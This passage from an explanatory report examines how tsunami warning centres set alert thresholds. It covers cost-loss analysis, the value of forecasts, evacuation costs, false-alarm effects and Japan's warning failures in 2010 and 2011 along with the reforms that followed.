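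The same arithmetic gives a rough check on Hawaii. If three in four warnings there were false, an evacuation had, on average, a one in four chance of being needed. At $30 million to $70 million each, the evacuations were worth their cost overall if they prevented $120 million to $280 million of harm in each real tsunami. A tsunami like the one in 1946, which killed 159 people, would meet that threshold on any modern valuation of life. Some individual evacuations may still not have been worth their cost, because the strength of the evidence varied from one to the next.

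### Losses that acting cannot prevent

An evacuation does not save buildings, roads or boats at their moorings. Richardson shows that the rule still holds if *L* counts only the loss that acting would prevent. If a tsunami would do $8 billion of harm, $3 billion of it to immovable property, the threshold is $50 million divided by $5 billion, or 1%. Dividing by the whole $8 billion would give 0.6%, which is too low. If the warning comes at night and only half the people get out in time, the evacuation prevents $2.5 billion of harm and the threshold rises to 2%.

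The option to wait also changes the calculation, because the rule assumes that the governor must decide now or never. Suppose the chance of a tsunami is 3%, and a deep-ocean sensor will show in an hour whether one is coming. Evacuating then would still prevent $4 billion of the $5 billion in losses. Evacuating now costs $50 million. Waiting costs nothing if there is no tsunami and $1.05 billion if there is one, which averages $31.5 million. The governor should wait, even though 3% is well above the cost-loss ratio. In this case, evacuating at once is worth it only if the chance of a tsunami is above about 4.8%.

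Hawaii often has this choice, but a Mediterranean town with a wave 15 minutes away does not, so the town's threshold should stay near the plain cost-loss ratio. *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté-Cornell, 1986) gives a general method for choosing warning thresholds that accounts for this trade-off between false alerts and lead time.

### How much a forecast is worth

The cost-loss rule also gives a way to measure whether a warning centre is any use. **Relative economic value** compares what a user spends with the centre's warnings against two benchmarks. The lower one is what the user would spend knowing only the base rate, in which case the best policy is either to act every time or never to act, whichever is cheaper. The upper one is what the user would spend with perfect forecasts. Then

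*V* = (*E*_base − *E*_forecast) / (*E*_base − *E*_perfect),

where each *E* is an average expense. A value of 1 means that the forecasts are as good as perfect ones, and 0 means that the user gains nothing from them.

Return to the invented centre that faces 1,000 earthquakes, 20 of them dangerous. It gives 19 correct warnings and 49 false ones, and misses one tsunami. With the same $50 million and $5 billion:

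- Evacuating after every earthquake would cost $50 billion, and never evacuating would cost $100 billion, so the baseline is $50 billion.
- Following the centre costs $3.4 billion for 68 evacuations and $5 billion for the missed tsunami, or $8.4 billion.
- Perfect forecasts would cost $1 billion for 20 evacuations.

The value is 41.6/49, or about 0.85. The centre provides 85% of the benefit of perfect foresight, although 72% of its warnings are false.

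If the evacuation would prevent only $125 million of loss, the value of the same warnings falls to about −0.7, and the coast would do better to ignore them. A user who obeys every warning gains only if the cost-loss ratio is below 28%, the share of this centre's warnings that prove right. A user with a ratio under about 0.1% would do better to evacuate after every earthquake, because a dangerous tsunami follows one in 932 of the earthquakes for which the centre issues no warning. The value of the warnings is highest where the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. Richardson shows that the value then equals the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, which is 0.90 here.

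These figures depend on the past being a fair guide to the future. CAWCR's *Cost/loss model and the relative value*, a note on checking forecasts, warns that users may get less than the potential value if they chose their threshold from too small a sample. This is a risk for tsunami centres, which have very small samples.

Forecasts can be tested on simulated tsunamis. In *Real-time probabilistic tsunami forecasting via generative AI*, Oishi, Furumura and Imamura (2026) used 200 simulated events on the coast near Sendai, Japan, to test a model that generates 51 possible flood maps from offshore readings. They compared it with a fixed hazard map showing the area flooded in 2011. The fixed map had limited value because it tended to mark too wide an area and still missed some flooding. An overconfident version of the model lost some of its value at low cost-loss ratios, where they place decisions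 about saving lives. This is to be expected, because a user with a low threshold acts on unlikely outcomes, and an overconfident forecast leaves out too many of them.

### The smoke detector principle

The same argument applies beyond weather and waves. Manufacturers make smoke alarms sensitive enough to go off when someone burns toast, because a less sensitive alarm might miss a fire. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) uses this reasoning to explain why natural selection has left people with so much anxiety, pain and vomiting. These defences usually do little harm, while failing to use one when it is needed can be fatal.

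Nesse gives the example of hearing a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and a lion attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000, so running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. He concludes that 99% of such flights will be false alarms. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, he recalls that he could not at first believe his calculations. The 99% figure holds only for noises at the threshold, since people also run from noises that are much more likely to be lions. Better information, such as when lions sound less like the wind, allows the same safety with fewer false alarms.

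In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford, also uses the smoke alarm but draws a more cautious lesson, because people may switch off an alarm that sounds too often. She wants the threshold set where people will still respond and will have enough time to do so. Her 1986 method therefore included a model of how people respond, given what they remember of earlier alerts. She also argues that balancing the two errors requires a value judgement.

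Another objection is that people and animals face the same choice again and again. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) models an animal that loses one unit of energy at each step and gains two by foraging. It dies if it runs out of energy or forages while a predator is near. In this model the animal should flee less readily where predators are common, contrary to standard theory, because it would starve if it hid every time, and hiding only postpones the danger. When the model includes a risk of death from other causes, the animal becomes more cautious as predators go from rare to fairly common, then bolder again as they become very common.

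This matters less for tsunamis than it might seem, because leaving the shore today does not force a town to face more tsunamis later, and one lost working day does not use up a rich state's reserves. Trimmer and colleagues note that the standard result returns if fleeing leaves the animal's reserves unchanged. But a fishing crew that lives from day to day, on a coast with frequent alerts, is in a position similar to the animal's. After several lost catches in a row, going out despite a warning may be reasonable.

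### Fixing one error in advance

The cost-loss rule needs a probability and two amounts of money, and a government may know none of them. Statisticians often use a different method, named after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed it around 1930. They set the highest rate they will tolerate for one type of error, such as 5% for false alarms, and then look for the rule that makes the other type as rare as possible.

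Neyman and Pearson proved that the best such rule depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the earthquake is dangerous than if it is harmless. The centre should warn when this ratio passes a cutoff. The cost-loss rule leads to the same kind of test, and the two approaches differ only in where the cutoff comes from. Under the cost-loss rule, with a base rate *b*, the cutoff is

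(1 − *b*)/*b* × *C*/(*L* − *C*).

With the $50 million evacuation, the $5 billion loss and a base rate of 2%, the cutoff is about 0.5. The governor should evacuate even on evidence that slightly favours a harmless earthquake, because the base rate is already above the 1% threshold. With a base rate of 0.1%, the cutoff is about 10, so the evidence must be at least about ten times as likely under a dangerous earthquake as under a harmless one.

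A Neyman-Pearson cutoff does not account for the base rate or the costs, so it can lead to evacuations that cost more than they save. For example, suppose two coasts each have a warning centre with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and an evacuation costs $50 million and prevents $500 million of loss if the earthquake is dangerous. If 20 of 1,000 earthquakes on the first coast are dangerous, there will be 68 evacuations, which cost $3.4 billion and prevent $9.5 billion of loss. If only 2 of 1,000 are dangerous on the second coast, there will be about 52 evacuations, which cost $2.6 billion and prevent less than $1 billion of loss.

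Limiting one type of error and accepting the other is still reasonable when nobody can estimate the base rate, or when officials cannot agree on what a disaster would cost. For tsunamis, they would probably limit missed events and accept the false alarms that result. In the test on thirteen Mediterranean earthquakes, keeping misses under 1% of points meant over-warning at about half of the points. Choosing 1% is a judgement about how bad a missed tsunami is, but people can agree on it without putting a price on the disaster.

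### What evacuations cost

Estimates of *C* vary so much that the threshold can change by a factor of nearly thirty. Wood, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Community disruptions and business costs for distant tsunami evacuations*, converted three estimates for Hawaii to 2016 dollars. The earliest, by the Hawaiian researcher Doak Cox, was about $3 million for a three-hour evacuation on a normal working day. The other two were $86.2 million for the 1986 evacuation of Waikīkī and $88.2 million for a 1996 warning. With a preventable loss of $5 billion, Cox's figure gives a threshold of 0.06%, and the 1986 figure gives 1.7%. The $86.2 million is about $39 million in 1986 dollars, so it is probably the source of Haghani and Shahhoseini's figure of roughly US$40 million.

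Wood and colleagues also made their own estimate for California, based on a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Chile whose waves would take more than 12 hours to arrive. They compared evacuating the whole official tsunami zone with evacuating only the area this tsunami was expected to threaten. The wider evacuation would move about 179,000 more residents and 159,000 more employees for 24 to 36 hours. Over 36 hours, it would cost businesses about $122 million, households about $13 million and public shelters about $1 million. Manufacturers, who would bear a third of the business cost, may be able to make up lost output later, but restaurants and shops are less likely to recover lost sales.

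These totals exclude any harm to the people who evacuate. Wood and colleagues point out that medical staff must interrupt patient care, and that many organisations in the zone look after people with limited mobility. Paté-Cornell lists the human risks of a mass evacuation among the costs of a false alert.

A planner can compare the deaths an evacuation causes with the deaths it prevents, without putting a price on lives. Suppose, for illustration, that evacuating a coast kills two people through road accidents and interrupted care, and that doing so before a real tsunami would save 1,000. Counting only lives, the evacuation is worth ordering if the chance of a tsunami is above 0.2%, which is lower than the 1% in the main example. If the tsunami were smaller and the evacuation would save only 20 people, the threshold would be 10%.

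### Adding the cost of lost trust

A false alarm may also make people less likely to respond to the next warning. Cox (1979), in *Economic justification of tsunami research*, called the resulting casualties the deferred costs of false alarms, and estimated these costs for Hawaii at about $42,000 a year. He estimated that responding to a false alarm cost about $777,000 each time, or $264,000 a year on average. Together, the deferred and response costs came to $306,000 a year, and Cox argued that a research programme able to cut this by 80% would justify spending $307,000 a year for ten years.

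Based on the yearly figures, a false alarm occurred roughly every three years. At that rate, each one had a deferred cost of about $124,000, which adds 16% to the immediate cost.

The cost-loss rule can include this. Let *D* be the extra loss in later tsunamis, on average, because of one false alarm now. An evacuation costs *C* if the tsunami comes and *C* + *D* if it does not, so evacuating is worthwhile when

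*p* > (*C* + *D*) / (*L* + *D*).

With *C* at $50 million and *L* at $5 billion, the threshold moves as follows.

| Deferred cost of one false alarm | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| $8 million (Cox's 16%) | 1.2% |
| $50 million | 2.0% |
| $500 million | 10% |

With Cox's proportions, the deferred cost hardly matters. It would raise the threshold to 10% only if each false alarm did a tenth as much damage as a tsunami that strikes without warning. Even then, nine in ten warnings issued at a 10% probability would be false.

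The plausible range lies between. Suppose that a false alarm leads 5% of people to ignore the next real warning, and that there is a 25% chance that a damaging tsunami comes before the memory fades. Then *D* is 5% of 25% of $5 billion, or $62.5 million, and the threshold is 2.2%. The actual size of the cry-wolf effect is an empirical question. Mackie (2023) writes in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* that people usually still respond to warnings if they understand why the earlier alarm was false.

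Missed events also damage trust, as Paté-Cornell notes. A rule that counts the trust lost through false alarms should therefore count the trust lost through missed events too, which increases the loss from not warning and lowers the threshold again.

### Users who tolerate few false alarms

Roulston and Smith asked what a forecaster should do if the threshold for issuing a warning affects how people respond. They began with Aesop's shepherd boy. Six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to help, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, so the cost-loss ratio is $60 to $600, or 0.1. By that ratio, the boy was right to cry wolf whenever the probability of a wolf was above 10%, even if up to 90% of his alarms were false. But the villagers stopped coming after about two in three of his alarms had been false.

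In their model, a fraction *q* of people act on a warning, and *q* falls as the threshold *t* falls, because a lower threshold brings more false alarms:

*q* = *t*^λ.

The exponent λ measures intolerance of false alarms. At λ = 0 everyone always responds and the ordinary cost-loss rule applies. With a cost-loss ratio of 1% and λ = 0.2, only 40% of people respond if the centre warns at a forecast probability of 1%, but 79% do if it warns at 30%. When high-probability forecasts are common, the best threshold is about 30%, and using it instead of 1% cuts the average cost by more than half. If users are less patient (λ = 1) and acting costs very little, the best threshold rises to 58%. Roulston and Smith noted that this was close to the 60% the UK Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high under the ordinary rule.

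This case for warning less often depends on the centre being able to replace its uncertain warnings with confident ones. For rare events, forecast probabilities are hardly ever high, so a centre with a high threshold would mostly stay silent. Roulston and Smith found that when events are rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms, adjusting the threshold cuts the average cost by less than 5%.

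For a coast where the forecast probability averages 2%, with a cost-loss ratio of 1% and λ at 0.2, their equations give a best threshold of about 1.6%. Using it lowers the total cost by only about 2%. Warnings then deliver about 42% of the savings they would if everyone responded, compared with 40% at the original threshold. If people on such a coast do distrust the warnings, adjusting the threshold recovers very little of the lost savings, and officials would have to win back trust by other means.

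Roulston and Smith chose the formula for *q* because it is simple, and they say that the real relationship is poorly understood. They also note that people watch what their neighbours do, so a community's response may not be the sum of separate individual decisions.

### Putting a number on lives

When a loss consists mainly of deaths, *L* depends on how much a government would spend to prevent one. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure that US federal agencies use, $5 billion corresponds to 500 deaths. Halving the value of a life doubles the threshold for the same 500 deaths, from 1% to 2%. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, accept that disaster losses include human suffering, but point out that nobody can calculate the value of a forecast without giving that suffering a number.

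Cox had the same problem with deferred costs, since they too were mostly deaths and injuries. His paper cites a 1967 article by Dorothy Rice and Barbara Cooper, who valued a life by the earnings the person would have had. This approach usually gives much lower values than governments use today, so a modern version of his $42,000 would probably be several times larger, even after adjusting for inflation.

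If *L* and *D* consist entirely of lives, valuing lives more highly makes false alarms more acceptable. A higher value raises the deferred cost, *D*, but it raises the loss from a missed tsunami, *L*, in the same proportion. If *D* starts at $8 million, multiplying the value of a life by ten lowers the threshold from 1.2% to about 0.26%. However high the value goes, the threshold never falls below 0.16%, the point at which the deaths that false alarms cause later equal the deaths that warnings prevent now. Even someone who refuses to weigh money against lives should therefore not warn on every tremor.

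Richardson describes a way to find a threshold without putting a price on the outcomes. A mayor chooses between an unnecessary evacuation and a gamble that carries a small chance of an unwarned disaster and otherwise no loss. The chance is raised until the mayor cannot decide between the two, and that chance is the mayor's threshold. Many people would pick a lower threshold than a calculation of average costs suggests, because they are averse to risk and would accept extra losses to avoid a catastrophe.

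### One siren for many users

Even with perfect probabilities, no single threshold suits everyone on a coast. Richardson lists cost-loss ratios from studies of weather forecasts, including 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. The differences are probably greater on a threatened coast. A surfer who leaves the water loses an afternoon but may save their life. A hospital may endanger its sickest patients by moving them, so it should require a higher probability before evacuating, or move people upstairs instead.

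A centre that issues one alert has to pick a threshold that will be wrong for many of these users. The 98th percentile in the Italian slides suits someone whose cost-loss ratio is 2%. If the same percentile applies to both alert levels, the choice also assumes that an Advisory and a Watch have the same ratio, although the actions they prompt differ in cost and the waves differ in the harm they do.

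Roulston and Smith would prefer forecasters to issue only probabilities and leave the decisions to others, because a forecaster who gives a plain yes or no has to assume both a cost-loss ratio and a tolerance for false alarms, usually without saying so. Issuing only probabilities would work well for a port or a railway, which can calculate its own threshold in advance, but less well for a family on a beach with ten minutes to leave. A siren also cannot express a percentage. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) reports that in earlier studies people made better decisions with probabilities than with a single best guess, but still fell short of the best possible results.

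Local officials already apply their own thresholds, as Reggio Calabria did when it closed its shore in response to a green notice. Keeping people off a beach for an afternoon costs little, so the chance of a wave may have been high enough to justify the closure even though it was too low for an official alert.

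## What did Japan learn from one warning too high and one too low?

Twice within thirteen months, the Japan Meteorological Agency told people in Iwate, a prefecture on the north-east coast, to expect a tsunami of 3 metres. In February 2010 the highest gauge reading there was 1.2 metres, and an agency official apologised. In March 2011 more than 10 metres of water came ashore, and around 20,000 people died or went missing along the coast. Japan then rewrote its warning rules. The new rules deal mainly with underestimates like the one in 2011, and they would have made the 2010 overestimate look worse.

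### 28 February 2010: too high

The magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck Chile at 15:34 Japanese time on 27 February, so the agency had most of a day to prepare its forecast. According to Ozaki's *Tsunami generated by the 2010 Chilean Earthquake*, the agency simulated the waves crossing the Pacific, and the results agreed well with readings from deep-ocean buoys and from tide gauges in Hawaii. Using the simulation and its database of stored scenarios, the agency forecast waves of more than 3 metres in the north-east. At 9:33 the next morning it issued its highest alert, a major tsunami warning, for the Pacific coast of Aomori, Iwate and Miyagi prefectures. This was the first in 17 years, according to The Irish Times' *Japan apologises for tsunami alert*.

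The highest gauge readings were about 1.2 metres, and a survey team later found water marks at 1.9 metres in Rikuzentakata. The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of between 1.6 and 2.5. This was an ordinary error, since Selva and colleagues allow a factor of 2.7 in either direction around each simulated height.

The warning was also only one level too high. The waves were 1 to 2 metres high, which called for an ordinary tsunami warning. They flooded 57 houses and damaged more than 16,000 aquaculture installations, according to the Cabinet Office's *On the tsunami from the earthquake off central Chile*.

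The agency lifted the last advisory some 25 hours after the first alert. Yasuo Sekita, an agency official, told reporters that the warning had been "a bit excessive" and apologised that it had lasted so long. Its length was arguably easier to defend. The first waves reached the main islands at about 14:00, but the largest at Sendai port came at 20:52, so an all-clear in the afternoon would have sent people back too early.

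*Model response to Chile quake?* (Schiermeier, 2010) reported that researchers had concluded within little more than two hours of the earthquake that damage outside Chile was unlikely. Some experts thought the Pacific-wide alerts were wise, while others thought they were a costly overreaction. Dailin Wang of the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center, which had issued its own ocean-wide warning, told reporters that centres "cannot underwarn", but that they lose credibility if they cry wolf all the time.

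### How many people left?

Estimates of the share who evacuated in 2010 run from under 4% to almost 40%, mostly because they count different things.

The official total of people told to leave, 1,685,750 in 189 municipalities, combines evacuation orders with evacuation advisories, which are weaker. The Japan Times, citing the Kyodo news agency, reported 522,000 people under evacuation orders, a figure that probably excludes advisories. *On the evacuation Public attitudes to the 2010 Chili Tsunami attack*, by Itoh, Usami and Kikkawa, gives a similar number for orders alone, more than 490,000. Its figure for advisories, 130,000, is about a million too low to match the official total, so it may be an early count or a misprint.

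According to the disaster researcher Yoshiaki Kawata, cited in Cyranoski's *Japan Faces Up to Failure of Its Earthquake Preparations*, 62,000 people sought shelter, or 3.7% of the total. The National Institute for Land and Infrastructure Management gives 3.8%. The Yomiuri newspaper's figure of 6% counts only residents of areas warned of large waves. In Iwate, 7,000 of the 82,291 people under evacuation orders, or 8.5%, had moved by 4 p.m., an hour before the largest wave at the port of Kuji, according to PreventionWeb's *Japan*.

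A government survey found far more. The Cabinet Office and the Fire and Disaster Management Agency (2010), in *Results of the emergency survey of residents on tsunami evacuation*, posted questionnaires to 5,000 residents in the major warning area and got 2,007 back. Of those who replied, 37.5% said they had evacuated. People who left may have been more likely to reply, but even if nobody else had left, the evacuees who replied would make up 15% of the 5,000 residents.

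The low figures probably miss people who went to relatives, drove uphill or came home early. *Social Correspondences to Urge Residents to Evacuate at Tsunami Arrival* (Kanai and Katada, 2011) found that most evacuees returned once the forecast arrival time had passed with no wave or a small one. The true share who evacuated in the most threatened places was probably well above 4% and below 37%, and some of those who stayed were in little danger. In the government survey, just over half of those who stayed said they believed they were on ground the sea would not reach.

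Many people also received no evacuation order. The Institute of Scientific Approaches for Fire and Disaster (2011), in *Survey of municipal responses to the 2010 Chile tsunami*, found that about 60% of municipalities under an ordinary tsunami warning issued neither an evacuation order nor an advisory. Among those with written criteria for evacuation, 64% followed them. The institute traced the pattern back to 1989, when a warning came before dawn and only four towns told people to leave, although far more had plans requiring it. It argued that officials err on the side of caution when they write a plan but fear a false alarm when they have to carry it out.

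One official asked the agency to think seriously about how residents would react to constant warnings followed by nothing. Another could not tell whether the forecast heights already included a safety margin, so had added one. In a report published in February 2011, the institute recommended that any tsunami warning should trigger an evacuation order, without leaving the decision to mayors.

### 11 March 2011: too low

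The earthquake began at 14:46 and had a magnitude of 9.0, the largest ever recorded in Japan. The agency issued its first warning at 14:49, based on an estimated magnitude of 7.9. The earthquake's seismic moment was about 45 times larger than that estimate implied.

The Japan Meteorological Agency's quick estimate was low because its method relies on fast shaking, according to the agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013). The method uses the strongest shaking with a period of up to about five seconds, which instruments can measure almost at once. But above a magnitude of about 8, an earthquake puts its extra energy mostly into much slower waves, so the fast shaking hardly grows and a magnitude 9 earthquake looks like a magnitude 8.

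The mistaken estimate of magnitude 7.9 also looked plausible. Government scientists had put the chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 off Miyagi within 30 years at 99%. An earthquake of 7.9 in roughly the same place seemed to be the expected one, so the agency accepted the estimate.

A better measure, moment magnitude, includes the slow waves but takes about 15 minutes. That day the shaking exceeded the range of most of Japan's sensitive seismometers, and the agency had no moment magnitude until about 15:40, when it had analysed records from around the world. By then it had corrected the warning twice, using instruments at sea.

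| Time | New evidence | Forecast for Miyagi | Forecast for Iwate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:49–14:50 | Quick magnitude of 7.9 | 6 m | 3 m |
| 15:14 | GPS buoy 10 km off Kamaishi | over 10 m | 6 m |
| 15:30–15:31 | Further offshore and coastal readings | over 10 m | over 10 m |

The correction could have come sooner. *Interviewing insights regarding the fatalities* (Ando, Ishida and colleagues, 2013) notes that a pressure gauge on the seabed farther out had recorded a tsunami of 2 metres at 14:55 and 5.2 metres at 15:00. The usual formula for how waves grow in shallow water gives roughly 12 and 30 metres at the coast. The agency was receiving the readings live, but it had no procedure for basing a warning on them until a year later.

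### Who heard the correction

Between about 15:20 and 15:35, the tsunami struck most of the towns that Ando and colleagues studied, so the forecast of over 10 metres for Iwate arrived with the water or after it. Most people there never received either correction. The earthquake had cut the electricity, so televisions did not work, and few families had a battery radio. Towns still had outdoor loudspeakers, but echoes made the announcements hard to understand.

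The Cabinet Office's *Survey of behaviour and attitudes during tsunami evacuation*, which covered 218 people in evacuation shelters, shows how many heard the updated forecasts. Of the 40 people in Kamaishi, Iwate, who remembered hearing a forecast height, 30 had heard 3 metres, two had heard 6, and none had heard 10. In Natori, Miyagi, 8 of 21 had heard 10 metres. People who delayed leaving waited 37 minutes on average in Natori and 14 in Kamaishi, so those in Natori may have had more time to hear the update.

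For some people, the first forecast was worse than no forecast. The president of an ironworks in Kamaishi heard the 3-metre forecast and knew that the town had a huge new breakwater at the mouth of its bay. He let his staff go home instead of sending them to the high ground directly behind the factory, and about 10 metres of water arrived.

### Did the earlier warnings cost lives?

In *The Great East Japan Earthquake and future tsunami evacuation measures*, Kawata argues that the 2010 forecast, which was too high, led officials and residents to assume that the 2011 wave would also be smaller than forecast. Most of the direct evidence for this comes from interviews.

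Ando and colleagues interviewed 150 survivors in six cities in April and June 2011, for about half an hour each. After the shaking, 103 of them did not leave at once, and the most common reason was that they expected a small tsunami. Of the 52 people who explained why they expected this, 27 mentioned the slow-rising 1960 tsunami from Chile, 22 mentioned earlier tsunami warnings, and 17 mentioned breakwaters. People could give more than one reason.

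The agency had issued 15 tsunami alerts of all grades in the preceding four years, and many were followed by small or negligible waves. The Cabinet Office lists only three full warnings for that period, two of them after earthquakes near Okinawa and the Ogasawara islands, far to the south. For most people in Iwate, the only recent warning above an advisory was probably the one in February 2010.

From 1980 until the 2011 disaster, Japan issued 25 tsunami warnings, and after 19 of them no gauge reached 1 metre. That false alarm ratio of 76% is almost the same as the figure quoted for Hawaii. Major warnings had a much better record. Japan issued only two between 1980 and 2010, and both accompanied disasters that killed more than 100 people. The 2010 warning was the first of that grade in three decades without such a disaster.

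The interviews show that some people who hesitated had earlier warnings in mind, but they cannot show how many people died as a result. Everyone interviewed had survived, and the people whom false alarms harmed most would be among the dead. Ando and colleagues wrote their 25 questions after the interviews and sorted the answers themselves, and they say their sample does not represent the whole coast. People also tend to give reasons that excuse what they did, a problem the National Institute for Land and Infrastructure Management raises about evacuation surveys in general.

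The effect of false alarms is also hard to isolate because almost everybody on that coast, including the people who ran at once, had lived through the same warnings. A researcher would have to compare people who had heard many false alarms with similar people who had heard few.

Kanai and Katada (2012), in *Decision-Making of Evacuation from Tohoku Tsunami in 2011*, surveyed residents along a large part of the Pacific coast about the 2010 and 2011 tsunamis. They seem to have found that about 60% of those who evacuated in 2010 did not do so in 2011, partly because they remembered waves smaller than forecast. But the survey also covered places that the 2011 tsunami did not destroy, so some people may have stayed because they were safe.

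Northern Japan had tsunami warnings in November 2006 and January 2007. The November forecast was for up to 2 metres, and 47% of the people surveyed in three exposed cities evacuated, but the waves were small. In January only 32% evacuated, and about a third of those who stayed said that the November tsunami had amounted to little. A cry-wolf effect would produce this pattern, but the January forecast was for only 1 metre, which could also have led people to stay at home.

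The effect in 2011 was also limited. Ando and colleagues estimate that 95% to 97% of people in the worst-hit areas got out. Of the 150 survivors, 44 said they left because of the shaking, 49 because of other people, 27 because they saw the water coming, and only 15 because of a loudspeaker or the media. The ground in Iwate and Miyagi had shaken for minutes, harder than almost anyone could remember, whereas nobody in Japan had felt the 2010 earthquake. Distrust of warnings probably does most harm when the warning is the only sign of danger.

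Official warnings still mattered. In *Evacuation Decisions during the Great East Japan Earthquake*, Schmöcker, Ji and colleagues used a far larger survey, of 10,384 survivors, and found that both the warning system and the behaviour of people nearby influenced who left. Thirty of the people Ando and colleagues interviewed said they would have left immediately if the first warning had forecast a tsunami of 10 to 15 metres. Such claims are easy to make afterwards, but the ironworks president's decision suggests that some were true.

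### The rules of 2013

The agency's new system began on 7 March 2013 and still issues a first warning within about three minutes. If the earthquake seems to be about magnitude 8 or more, or if quick checks suggest the estimate is too low, the agency now assumes the largest earthquake it considers possible in that area. One of the checks uses slower waves, and on the 2011 records it gives a magnitude of 8.8 within 140 seconds.

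A warning based on this assumption describes the expected tsunami as "huge" or "high" instead of giving heights in metres, and its headline may compare the event to 2011. The agency gives the heights about 15 minutes later, when it has better data. It reasoned that the first message must not be too low, because a power failure could stop people from receiving a second. A warning that is too high is easier to correct, since people who have evacuated can hear the all-clear at the shelter.

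The agency also cut the number of height classes from eight to five and now announces the top of each class.

| Forecast height | Announced height | Alert level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 1 m | 1 m | Advisory |
| Above 1 m, up to 3 m | 3 m | Warning |
| Above 3 m, up to 5 m | 5 m | Major warning |
| Above 5 m, up to 10 m | 10 m | Major warning |
| Above 10 m | Over 10 m | Major warning |

The figures now always contain a margin, which answers the official who did not know whether they did. The agency also stopped publishing small early readings while a warning is in force, and now reports only that it is observing a tsunami. In 2011 it had reported a first wave of 0.2 metres, which may have persuaded some people that the danger was slight.

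Some of these changes lower the warning threshold and others improve the information. Assuming the largest earthquake lowers the threshold, so the agency will sometimes announce a huge tsunami after an earthquake that turns out to be ordinary. This works like the envelope rule used in the Mediterranean, but it applies only to very large or doubtful earthquakes and lasts about 15 minutes. Such earthquakes are rare, so it should add few false alarms. The 80 new seismometers, which stay on scale during strong shaking, and the three new deep-ocean buoys improve the information and should help the agency correct warnings that are too high or too low.

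None of these changes would have prevented the error of 2010. The agency had the right magnitude and already had buoy readings, but its forecast height for Japan, above 3 metres, was too high. Under the new classes it would have announced that forecast as 5 metres, a larger overestimate than the one it apologised for.

### The record since

After the magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Chile in September 2015, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued only an advisory, with an announced height of 1 metre. *On the tsunami from the earthquake off central Chile* (Fire and Disaster Management Agency, 2015) lists first readings of 0.2 metres, the lowest height an advisory covers. The Meteorological Agency did not repeat its mistake of 2010, though the smaller earthquake made this easier.

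Other warnings have been too low. In November 2016, after an earthquake off Fukushima, Miyagi had only an advisory until a gauge at Sendai port showed 1.4 metres, and the agency then raised it to a warning. In January 2022 the eruption of an undersea volcano in Tonga sent waves across the Pacific. The agency said that evening that it expected no damage, but it issued a warning after midnight, when a gauge on the southern island of Amami had already passed 1 metre. The 2013 rules are about the size of earthquakes and could do little about a volcano. Miyake, Sato and colleagues (2025) studied the response on Amami and in Miyako, a city in Iwate, in *How local governments and residents responded to The Tsunami in Japan*.

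The hardest test came on 1 January 2024, when a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck the Noto peninsula on the Sea of Japan coast. The agency issued a tsunami warning within about two minutes. Ten minutes later it raised this to a major warning for Noto, the first since 2011, with an announced height of 5 metres. The gauge at the port of Wajima recorded at least 1.2 metres, and anyone judging by that gauge alone would have called the major warning a false alarm, much like the warning of February 2010. But survey teams found that water had run up to more than 4 metres in parts of Noto and nearly 6 metres farther along the coast, in the city of Joetsu. Run-up on land is usually higher than the wave at the shore, so these figures are not directly comparable with the gauge reading, but the major warning still looks justified.

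Timing was the weaker part, because the fault lay so close to land that the first waves reached some villages within minutes, before the major warning. No rule about heights could have given those people more time, and only the shaking came early enough to serve as a warning.

The Noto earthquake was also too small to trigger the rule about assuming the worst. The agency gave the expected tsunami height as a number, as it would have done before 2013, so the word "huge" seems never to have appeared in a real major warning. Nobody yet knows whether people would evacuate sooner on hearing "huge" than on hearing a number, or how they would feel about the next warning if a tsunami described that way turned out to be small.

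Researchers are still gathering evidence on how people respond to warnings. Japan evacuated parts of its Pacific coast in July 2025, and on 20 April 2026 an earthquake off Iwate brought tsunami warnings to Hokkaido, Aomori and Iwate. *Survey of residents on the earthquake off Sanriku of 20 April 2026* (Cabinet Office, 2026) collected 1,000 responses online in each of those three prefectures and asked, among other things, whether people had evacuated. Only 14% of the respondents were 70 or older, while about 65% of the dead in 2011 were 65 or older.

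## Do false alarms make people ignore the next warning?

Some people respond less after false alarms, but the effect is probably smaller than many officials fear. Interviews with Japanese survivors could not settle the question, because everyone on that coast had lived through the same warnings. Tornado warnings in the United States allow a better test. There are thousands a year, about three in four are false, and the share of false alarms varies by county, so researchers can compare people who have heard many false alarms with people who have heard few.

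### Cancelled shocks in the laboratory

Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, tested the fable of the boy who cried wolf on volunteers and published the results in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He warned them that a painful electric shock was coming, then cancelled it. In one version, three warnings led up to the shock, and the volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, he found every false alarm made the warnings less credible.

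Most of the volunteers who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. They seem to have acted on what they already believed about the warnings, which would make a loss of credibility harmful. But to isolate the effect of a false alarm, the experiments removed nearly every other influence, so the volunteers could not look at the sky, turn on the television or ask a neighbour.

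For years afterwards, researchers who studied real disasters mostly did not find the effect. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) lists studies of hurricanes, tornadoes and floods in which earlier false alarms made no clear difference.

### Two hurricanes that turned away

One of those studies, *Crying Wolf* by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998), covers two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996, Bertha and then Fran. The governor ordered almost identical evacuations of the whole coast for both, and both came ashore in North Carolina instead. Less than two weeks after Fran, the researchers interviewed 271 residents of two coastal towns at the entrances of large shops. They found that 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, so more people left the second time, even though the first evacuation had been a false alarm.

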